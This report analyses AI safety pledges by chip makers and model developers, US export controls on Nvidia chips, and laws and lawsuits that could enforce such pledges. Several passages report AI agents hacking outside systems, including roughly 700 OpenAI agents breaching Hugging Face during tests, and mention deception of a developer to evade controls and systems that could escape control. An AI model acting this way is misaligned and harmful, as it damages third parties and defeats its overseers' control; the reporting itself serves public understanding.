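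The formula leaves out the number of people harmed. It can therefore rate a factory robot that could crush a worker and a model that could help someone start an epidemic as equal risks, even though the epidemic could kill thousands of times as many people. The robot's hazard has a low probability (2 points), is permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and is easy to detect and uniform (0.5 + 1), so it scores 2 × 4 × 1.5 = 12. The epidemic has a very low probability (1), is permanent and rapid (2 + 1), and is latent and random (2 + 2), so it scores 1 × 3 × 4 = 12.

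Nvidia also tests frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. It lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination as the four hazards these models may present. The six frameworks compared earlier do not include discrimination among their dangers. However, Nvidia's list omits AI that speeds up AI research, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all cover.

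OpenAI and Nvidia differ most in what happens after a bad result. If a model gave a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, as in the earlier example, OpenAI could not release it without safeguards. Nvidia would probably put the model at level 5, so a committee would have to approve the assessment, but Nvidia has not stated in advance how much help with a weapon is too much. The committee may be independent of the product team, but it is still part of Nvidia. Nvidia describes removing a model from the market or deleting it as a "last resort" that "can be considered".

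A team can also lower a model's level, though not through safeguards alone. If engineers test a level 5 model for a narrow use and technically restrict it to that use, it can drop to level 4. Approval then passes from the committee to the head of a business unit, who may have sales targets to meet. Technical restrictions are also hard to maintain once people have downloaded a model, and Nvidia acknowledges that it then has fewer ways to reduce risk.

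Nvidia's testing is stronger for attacks on its models than for dangerous capabilities. Before release, Nvidia runs Garak, a public tool that tries many known attacks on a language model, and people then attack the model by hand. Other companies can run Garak on their own models, which makes it more useful to them than a private test. For dangerous capabilities, Nvidia would first have to adapt several of the tests it proposes. It suggests, for example, that an existing set of chemistry problems "could be repurposed" to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

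*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses frameworks on how they identify risks, analyze them, treat them and assign responsibility for them. Of these four areas, Nvidia's framework covers treatment in the most detail, with pages on filters, watermarks and access limits. It is weakest on analysis, because a team can calculate a model's score to within half a point without learning whether the model is safe enough to release.

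### What Nvidia took on by signing the White House Accord

Since the White House Accord addresses developers of frontier models, there are three ways to read the signature of a chip designer like Nvidia.

On the narrowest reading, Nvidia's commitments require almost nothing of it. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced in existence. That definition excludes a model that only equals the best one on the market, but the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia also joined, cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced.

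A more sensible reading is that Nvidia accepted the duties for its own most capable models, whatever it calls them. Companies seldom sign a page of duties in front of the president if none of those duties apply to them. Nvidia is also due to hire an auditor by the end of December, and its models are the obvious thing to audit.

The widest reading includes the chips. The best evidence for it is the accord's sentence that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, since Nvidia's technology is mainly its processors. But that sentence is about developing technology, not choosing customers, and none of the four layers would make sense for a shipment of chips. For example, Nvidia could not find out who bought a server by using an internal control that monitors whether a model behaves as intended.

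The middle reading, in which Nvidia's models are covered but its chip sales are not, therefore fits best. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing the scope of its audit. Investors should ask for the scope as well as the auditor's name, because an audit of one small Nemotron model would meet the deadline but reveal little about the company. Officials are unlikely to ask first, since the accord meant, in Duball's words, that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework".

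### Nvidia and its rivals as suppliers of computing power

For the sale itself, the important texts are contracts, customer checks, human rights policies and export law. Under US rules, a company needs a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A careful sale outside the United States goes roughly like this:

1. The seller compares the buyer and its owners with government lists of restricted companies.
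2. It asks where the chips will run and who will use them.
3. It looks for warning signs, such as a new company that orders thousands of processors for a building without enough electricity to run them.
4. It applies for a license if the destination or the customer requires one.
5. It writes limits on resale and use into the contract.

Chip companies' promises are weakest after delivery. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and each resale adds another company whose word Nvidia has to trust.

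On 3 December 2026, US senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. They also asked about what *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) calls his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang had resigned in November and returned to his post 11 days later.

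Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his prepared statement, Huang said Nvidia did not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to the summary at the top of CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

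How much a promise covers can depend on the word "knowingly". US export rules count awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. So a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. But a buyer with convincing papers may deceive a supplier that asks good questions, so smuggled chips alone don't prove that the supplier broke the law.

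Export controls focus on national security and leave out many harms. For example, a government can use legally bought chips to watch its own citizens. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011, cover such cases. Under them, a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

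Intel's human rights policy comes closest to applying this to chips. Intel accepts that it cannot always know or control what customers do with its products. If it learns of a concern that a business partner is using them to abuse human rights, it promises to restrict or end business with that partner until it is highly confident that the abuse is not happening. The policy therefore states when Intel must act and what it must do, which none of Qualcomm's six principles does. But the promise applies only once Intel learns of a concern. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a computing center that Chinese authorities used for surveillance in Xinjiang, and both companies said they had not known.

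Other suppliers have different kinds of influence:

- **Samsung** has ethics principles and a framework for AI on its devices. Neither deals with who buys its memory chips.
- **SK Hynix and Micron** choose who gets scarce memory, but no joint pledge gives them any duties.
- **Broadcom** knows more than most suppliers about what a chip is for, because it works on the design with customers such as Google and OpenAI. It could ask for safety terms in a design contract.
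- **ASML** needs export licenses from the Dutch government, which has not allowed it to ship its most advanced machines to China. That is a legal limit and not an AI commitment by ASML.
- **Huawei** sells AI processors to other Chinese companies, and the Chinese commitments it signed in 2024 do not deal with those sales.

### The dispute over selling chips to China

Nvidia has argued against tight limits on sales for years. Huang argues that China will get AI chips anyway, and that if Nvidia cannot sell them, Huawei will, and will use the revenue to improve its products and compete with Nvidia elsewhere. He also wants China's many AI researchers to keep writing software for American chips, because software written for one company's chips is expensive to move to another's. In 2025 he called the controls a failure. He has also said that the Chinese military would not build its systems on Nvidia's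 chips, since Washington could cut off the supply.

Anthropic opposes selling advanced chips to China. In a January 2025 essay, its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a while. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

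The two sides disagree mainly about how fast Chinese manufacturers can catch up. Suppose Chinese developers want three million advanced chips and domestic companies can make one million. If Nvidia sells them the other two million, their computing power triples. If Huawei could quickly make those two million itself, a ban would cost Nvidia its sales and change little else.

In 2025 the evidence favored Amodei. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia's output. Huawei has been trying to expand since then, so the figure is a poor guide to 2027. Huang's point about dependence also has a weakness, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025 even when the US government allowed the sales. This suggests that China intends to replace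 Nvidia whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell its chips in China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want those chips. They are also business partners, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. They still disagree very openly, which is a reason to think each means what it says.

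Anthropic and Nvidia have also argued about smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic called for stricter enforcement and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" about large, heavy equipment. Nvidia may have been right to doubt the lobster story, but in testimony in December 2026 Huang conceded the larger claim, that computers with Nvidia's chips are reaching China illegally.

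### The dispute over controls built into chips

If a middleman lies on the paperwork, a supplier could still check where the chips are after selling them. This is the idea behind the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: data center inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips.

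A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

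A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has stolen its key, but a slow reply proves much less because a busy network can cause the same delay as distance. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken, or in a storeroom. The method works best for deciding which data centers to inspect.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit them. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s. The US government wanted phone makers to use it and would have held the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the plan collapsed. Reber accepted features such as a phone's remote wipe because they are optional software that the owner controls.

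The danger to Nvidia's business is also real. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in one of its chips. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Brazil might have similar worries if American law required every advanced chip to report to a server.

These arguments are strong against a kill switch, which could let an attacker shut down thousands of machines at once. They are weaker against a location check, which lets an outsider measure a delay but not control the chip. They don't apply to inspections and attestations, because neither changes the chip.

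The industry has also disputed whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, by his account, they never put it in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked.

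Foster's account is weak evidence on its own because it rests on one supporter's memory of a private conversation. However, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could use reply times to estimate which country a chip was in. That makes his account believable, at least for honest customers who install the software. The association can still fairly call the method "untested" against smugglers who try to fool it.

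Location checks would also miss remote use, which needs no smuggling. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, pointed to reports that Chinese developers use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Those chips would pass every location test, so the cloud providers that rent them out would have to check their customers to stop this.

### Where US law stood in December 2026

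Until then, Nvidia had kept much of what it wanted. The US government allowed, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and no federal law required location checks.

Congressional leaders began working in the summer to put three export measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The measures were the Chip Security Act, a limit on China's access to chipmaking equipment, which would affect ASML, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports. China denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

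The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Scott agreed to attach the three bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His was the last approval the sponsors needed. The text of the defense bill came out on 8 December and included measures that would further restrict China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within days.

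President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, thinks Trump would have little choice because he wants the bill's military spending. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. He gave that estimate before the text appeared.

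### Which risks TSMC, Qualcomm and Nvidia cover

The table applies TSMC's policy, Qualcomm's principles and Nvidia's safety framework to the same seven risks.

| Risk | TSMC | Qualcomm | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own hiring software is unfair | Covered: someone is responsible, and TSMC assesses harm before use | A general belief in fairness | Not covered, unless the software is an Nvidia product |
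| A phone app misuses personal data | Not covered | A general belief in privacy | Covered only if the app uses an Nvidia model |
| The company's own model helps someone make a biological weapon | Not mentioned | A general belief in safety | Covered: a listed hazard |
| An AI agent acts without human control | Covered for critical decisions at TSMC | A belief in keeping people at the center | Covered for Nvidia's products by the score for autonomy |
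| AI systems use too much energy | Covered for TSMC's own systems | A belief in attention to environmental impact | Not among the four hazards listed for frontier models |
| Another developer trains a dangerous model on the company's chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Smugglers take the company's chips to China | Not covered; export law applies | Not covered; export law applies | Not covered; export law applies |

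Suppose a phone maker sells an assistant that answers health questions. It runs on a Qualcomm processor that TSMC made and uses a small Nvidia model. The assistant often tells older women that heart attack symptoms are harmless.

TSMC's policy does not apply, because TSMC made the chip but did not use the assistant. Under Qualcomm's principles, this kind of assistant should not exist, but the principles don't make anyone at Qualcomm responsible for finding out about it or acting on it.

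Nvidia's duties for a model depend on who built it and for what purpose. If Nvidia builds a model that only generates text, takes no actions by itself and isn't meant for a particular industry, the model scores 1 for use, 2 for capability and 1 for autonomy. That puts it at level 2, which requires engineers to record test results. If Nvidia had designed the same model for healthcare, it would be at level 3, and the engineers would also have to record safeguards and review them periodically. If another developer had trained the model on Nvidia's processors, Nvidia would not have had to record anything.

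## How to tell whether a commitment can be enforced

The women who got bad advice from the phone assistant could not sue Qualcomm for failing to live up to its belief in safe AI. A public promise is not a contract with everyone who reads it. Under American law, a person can usually enforce a promise only if they gave something in return for it or reasonably relied on it to their cost. A voluntary commitment gains force when some other law attaches a consequence to breaking it, or to describing it falsely. These are the main routes:

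| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Penalty | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state attorney general | The developer broke its own safety framework, failed to publish or report something, or misled people about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state attorney general | Much the same | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue |
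| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer broke the Act's duties or refused to cooperate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, private parties | A statement was misleading, or a practice was unfair | Orders to stop; fines that vary by state | Almost any business |
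| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A statement misled investors on something important | Fines and damages | Companies that sell shares or other securities |
| Contract | The other party | The company broke a term | Damages or the end of the contract | Whoever signed |
| Shareholder vote | Shareholders | Nothing, but they need votes | Usually none, because most such votes are advisory | Companies with listed shares |
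| Board duties | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors acted in bad faith | Damages, which directors or their insurers pay to the company | Most corporations |

### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

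*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject, but must then keep those promises. For example, if a framework promises that outside experts will test every new frontier model for biological risks before release, the attorney general can sue if the company skips the test. If the framework promises outside experts only "as needed", the company can skip the test and explain that it saw no need.

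A developer may also change its framework, including by dropping a promise, but it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Because the rule also covers statements in blog posts and interviews, it may matter more than the duty to follow the framework.

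The penalties are small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One violation would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue at most 0.002% of that revenue. The penalty clause has no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a company that released three models without a promised test broke the law once or three times.

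The law also does not cover some of the incidents that have most worried the public. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only if OpenAI's model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, and if this deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

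Enforcement also depends on which document the law applies to. The attorney general would have a simpler case over a broken promise in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework than over one in its Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI could argue that the latter was never part of its legal framework. A company with two such documents can put its boldest promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

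New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, as in California, but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

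New York goes further in one respect, barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. Failing to file costs a developer $1,000 a day, according to the State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, or $365,000 a year. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which outsiders can easily check. Private parties can't sue under the version of the act signed in December, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

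### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

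The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A developer with €100 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

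The code of practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Nvidia, Apple, Samsung and the large Chinese developers were also not on the list.

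Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. It has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission can't fine signatories simply for departing from the code, because it has to show a breach of the Act, but signatories that depart from the code would lose their easiest defense.

The code also sets a minimum for what a signatory must promise. Risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not reached, according to a passage that METR quotes. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds but leaves their quality to the developer.

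The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which links to a summary of Euronews's report, mentions that legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. One likely reason is that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

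### Consumer protection and the cases in court

The FTC and state attorneys general can act when a company misleads its customers, and they have used this power to enforce voluntary promises for decades. For example, the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield or its predecessor, programs for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that said it had joined was making a factual claim.

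The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but the company can face a large penalty if it then violates an FTC order. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy and accepted an order not to do so again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Whether the FTC will use this power on AI safety pledges depends partly on politics. When President Trump presented the White House Accord, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, as Duball noted. But the commission has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over consumer risks. According to Bot Mutiny, Axios reported that on 14 October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

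State attorneys general can act without the president's support. In 2026, New York widened its attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices (New York Insurance Association, *Bills on the Move*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, among other deceptions, that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Florida must show that this claim was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The fine is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

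The complaint also alleges negligence, based on duties that OpenAI "assumed voluntarily" as a condition of selling ChatGPT in Florida. That theory is broad. A narrower version, with more support in American law, holds that someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable if they do it carelessly and people relied on them. If a developer promised to monitor its agents and then neglected to do so, a company those agents hacked might make that argument against it.

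OpenAI got Florida's lawsuit moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida used OpenAI's public support for outside limits against the company, writing in the motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

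The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after the motion was filed and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including the Hugging Face incident.

**The Hugging Face case.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit by one nonprofit that seeks no damages, although Duball calls it a class action. LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without permission. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, during hacking tests that OpenAI ran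 without its usual cyber classifiers.

The suit combines two California laws. The computer crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a system without permission. The Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue over a business practice that breaks another law if that party lost money or property. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. A California law in force since January bars the argument that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), so OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted alone.

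OpenAI can still question whether it "knowingly" accessed anything, since it discovered the break-in only later, and whether LASST, which nobody hacked, has lost anything. It calls the suit "completely without merit".

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco and under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They claim that the companies' unlawful practices include letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack others or can escape control. They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

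Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites, for instance, Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help show that the companies knew about the risk, but they don't show that building the models is illegal, and no California statute prohibits the development of superintelligence. The plaintiffs have a stronger case on the hacking incidents, but those would support a much narrower order than an industry-wide freeze.

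None of the three cases requires proof that a company broke a joint pledge. Florida's case comes closest because the state treats statements about safety testing as part of a sale.

### Misleading investors

Securities law covers what a company tells people who might buy its shares. In an ordinary fraud case, investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The SEC can also sue, and doesn't need to prove that anyone lost money.

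Suppose a developer announces that an outside auditor has approved its safety controls, although no auditor has looked at them. When a newspaper reveals this, the share price falls from $100 to $97. If investors bought 200 million shares between the announcement and the newspaper report and still held them, they could claim up to $600 million, far more than California could collect for a single violation.

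The rules are stricter for a prospectus, the document with which a company offers its shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over an important false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. This is one reason prospectuses contain so many warnings, which make it hard for investors to complain later that they weren't told about a risk. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warned that the company might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports, citing Reuters.

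Vague promises carry much less legal risk for a company than factual claims. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's code of ethics, which HP had promoted to the public. Shareholders sued, but in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the code set out aspirations and did not claim that everyone at HP lived up to them. A court would probably also treat Google's promise of "appropriate human oversight" as an aspiration.

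Companies also have some protection when they make promises about the future. A company that says it will hire an auditor by December has not lied if it meant to and failed. A plaintiff would need evidence that the company never intended to hire one, such as an email in which an executive admits it.

### Contracts with customers and governments

A customer can avoid many of these difficulties by putting the promise into a contract. A bank that buys an AI system could require the developer to keep an external auditor, send the bank a yearly summary of the auditor's findings and tell it within 30 days if the auditor leaves. If the developer broke that term, the bank could end the contract or claim its losses without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive it.

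The difficulty is getting the term into a contract. Small customers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, which the developer may be able to change. Large banks and government agencies can negotiate, and could copy the wording of the White House Accord.

False claims cost a company more when its customer is the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misleads the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. However, the contract term the company broke must be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.

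Governments can also obtain a promise in return for something other than money. In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then agreed not to oppose its new corporate structure. The commitments allow a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent to halt the release of a model. Because OpenAI received something in exchange, the attorneys general have a much stronger case for enforcement than anyone who merely read its safety framework.

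### Shareholders and directors

Shareholders can propose a vote on a company's AI policy, but the board usually doesn't have to follow the result. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal asking the company to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, though a vote of that size puts some pressure on managers. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can't pass.

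Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's most important risks, and they must not ignore serious warnings. These cases are hard to win because shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just poor judgment. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim against the directors over their oversight of safety. The directors settled in 2021, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

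The board committees that the White House Accord calls for could make such a suit easier, because if a committee read about a serious fault and did nothing, its minutes would be evidence. A company without such a committee might leave less evidence, but it would have more trouble showing that its board had tried to oversee safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main company. Their directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, the public cannot sue to enforce this duty; only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

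### Which routes reach a chip company

The California, New York and EU rules above cover companies that train models. They do not apply to AMD or TSMC if the company sells no model of its own, regardless of what its customers train.

It is harder to tell which rules cover Nvidia's models. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. The model has 340 billion weights, and Nvidia trained it on about 9 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than a fifth of California's. If Nvidia publishes the figures for its newer models, the same calculation would show which rules cover them.

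Consumer protection law can apply to a company's statements about its suppliers or customers. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using factories that mistreated workers, and Nike publicly defended the conditions there. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike for false advertising. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year. Intel's promise to restrict business with partners that use its products to abuse human rights is specific enough for a similar claim, but Qualcomm's list of beliefs probably isn't. Since 2004, though, private plaintiffs in California have had to show that they lost money or property, which Kasky did not have to do.

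Securities law is the most reliable way to hold a chip company to what it says, because it applies whatever the company sells. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was driving its sales. A false statement about smuggled AI chips could lead to similar charges. TSMC's shares trade in New York, so American securities law also covers its statements to investors there.

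Chip companies can also face negligence suits over where their products end up. In December 2025, Ukrainians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. Plaintiffs must link a particular chip to a particular injury, often through several resellers, which is difficult. None of the chip companies is a defendant in the November suit against the developers.

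Contracts could extend enforcement furthest if companies chose to use them for this purpose. For example, Nvidia could require a large customer to have an external auditor for its models and stop deliveries if the customer did not comply. No law requires Nvidia to do this, and none of the joint pledges includes such a request.

### A missed deadline, route by route

Suppose that a signatory of the White House Accord, a listed company that trains frontier models, has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline. The failure would go through the routes like this:

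1. **The accord.** It carries no penalty. An official could complain, but a complaint is all that the accord itself supports.
2. **California law.** The attorney general would compare the failure with the company's framework. If the framework promises an external auditor by that date, the company could owe up to $1 million. If it only promises outside experts "as needed", as Google's does, the case stops there. The law also requires a framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord might count as one. But a company can describe its approach to audits without promising to have one.
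3. **New York law.** The RAISE Act takes effect that same morning. It would reach the failure only if the company's framework promised an auditor, so the case would probably stop at the same point.
4. **EU law.** The code of practice generally requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. An evaluator who tests a model is not the same as an auditor who checks the company's controls. The company could have the first without the second and comply with the code. If it had neither, the Commission could ask why.
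5. **Consumer protection law.** The FTC or a state would need evidence that the promise misled customers. A company that tried to hire an auditor and finished a few weeks late has a good defense. One that was already advertising "independently audited" AI does not.
6. **Securities law.** The missed date alone is not fraud if the company meant to keep it. And if the share price doesn't move when the news comes out, investors have no loss to claim.
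7. **Contracts.** A customer whose contract requires an external auditor can act at once. Other customers can't.
8. **Shareholders and the board.** Shareholders can ask questions and propose a vote. A suit against the directors would almost certainly fail on 1 January, because one late appointment is poor evidence of bad faith. It would be stronger a year later if the directors had known all along and done nothing.

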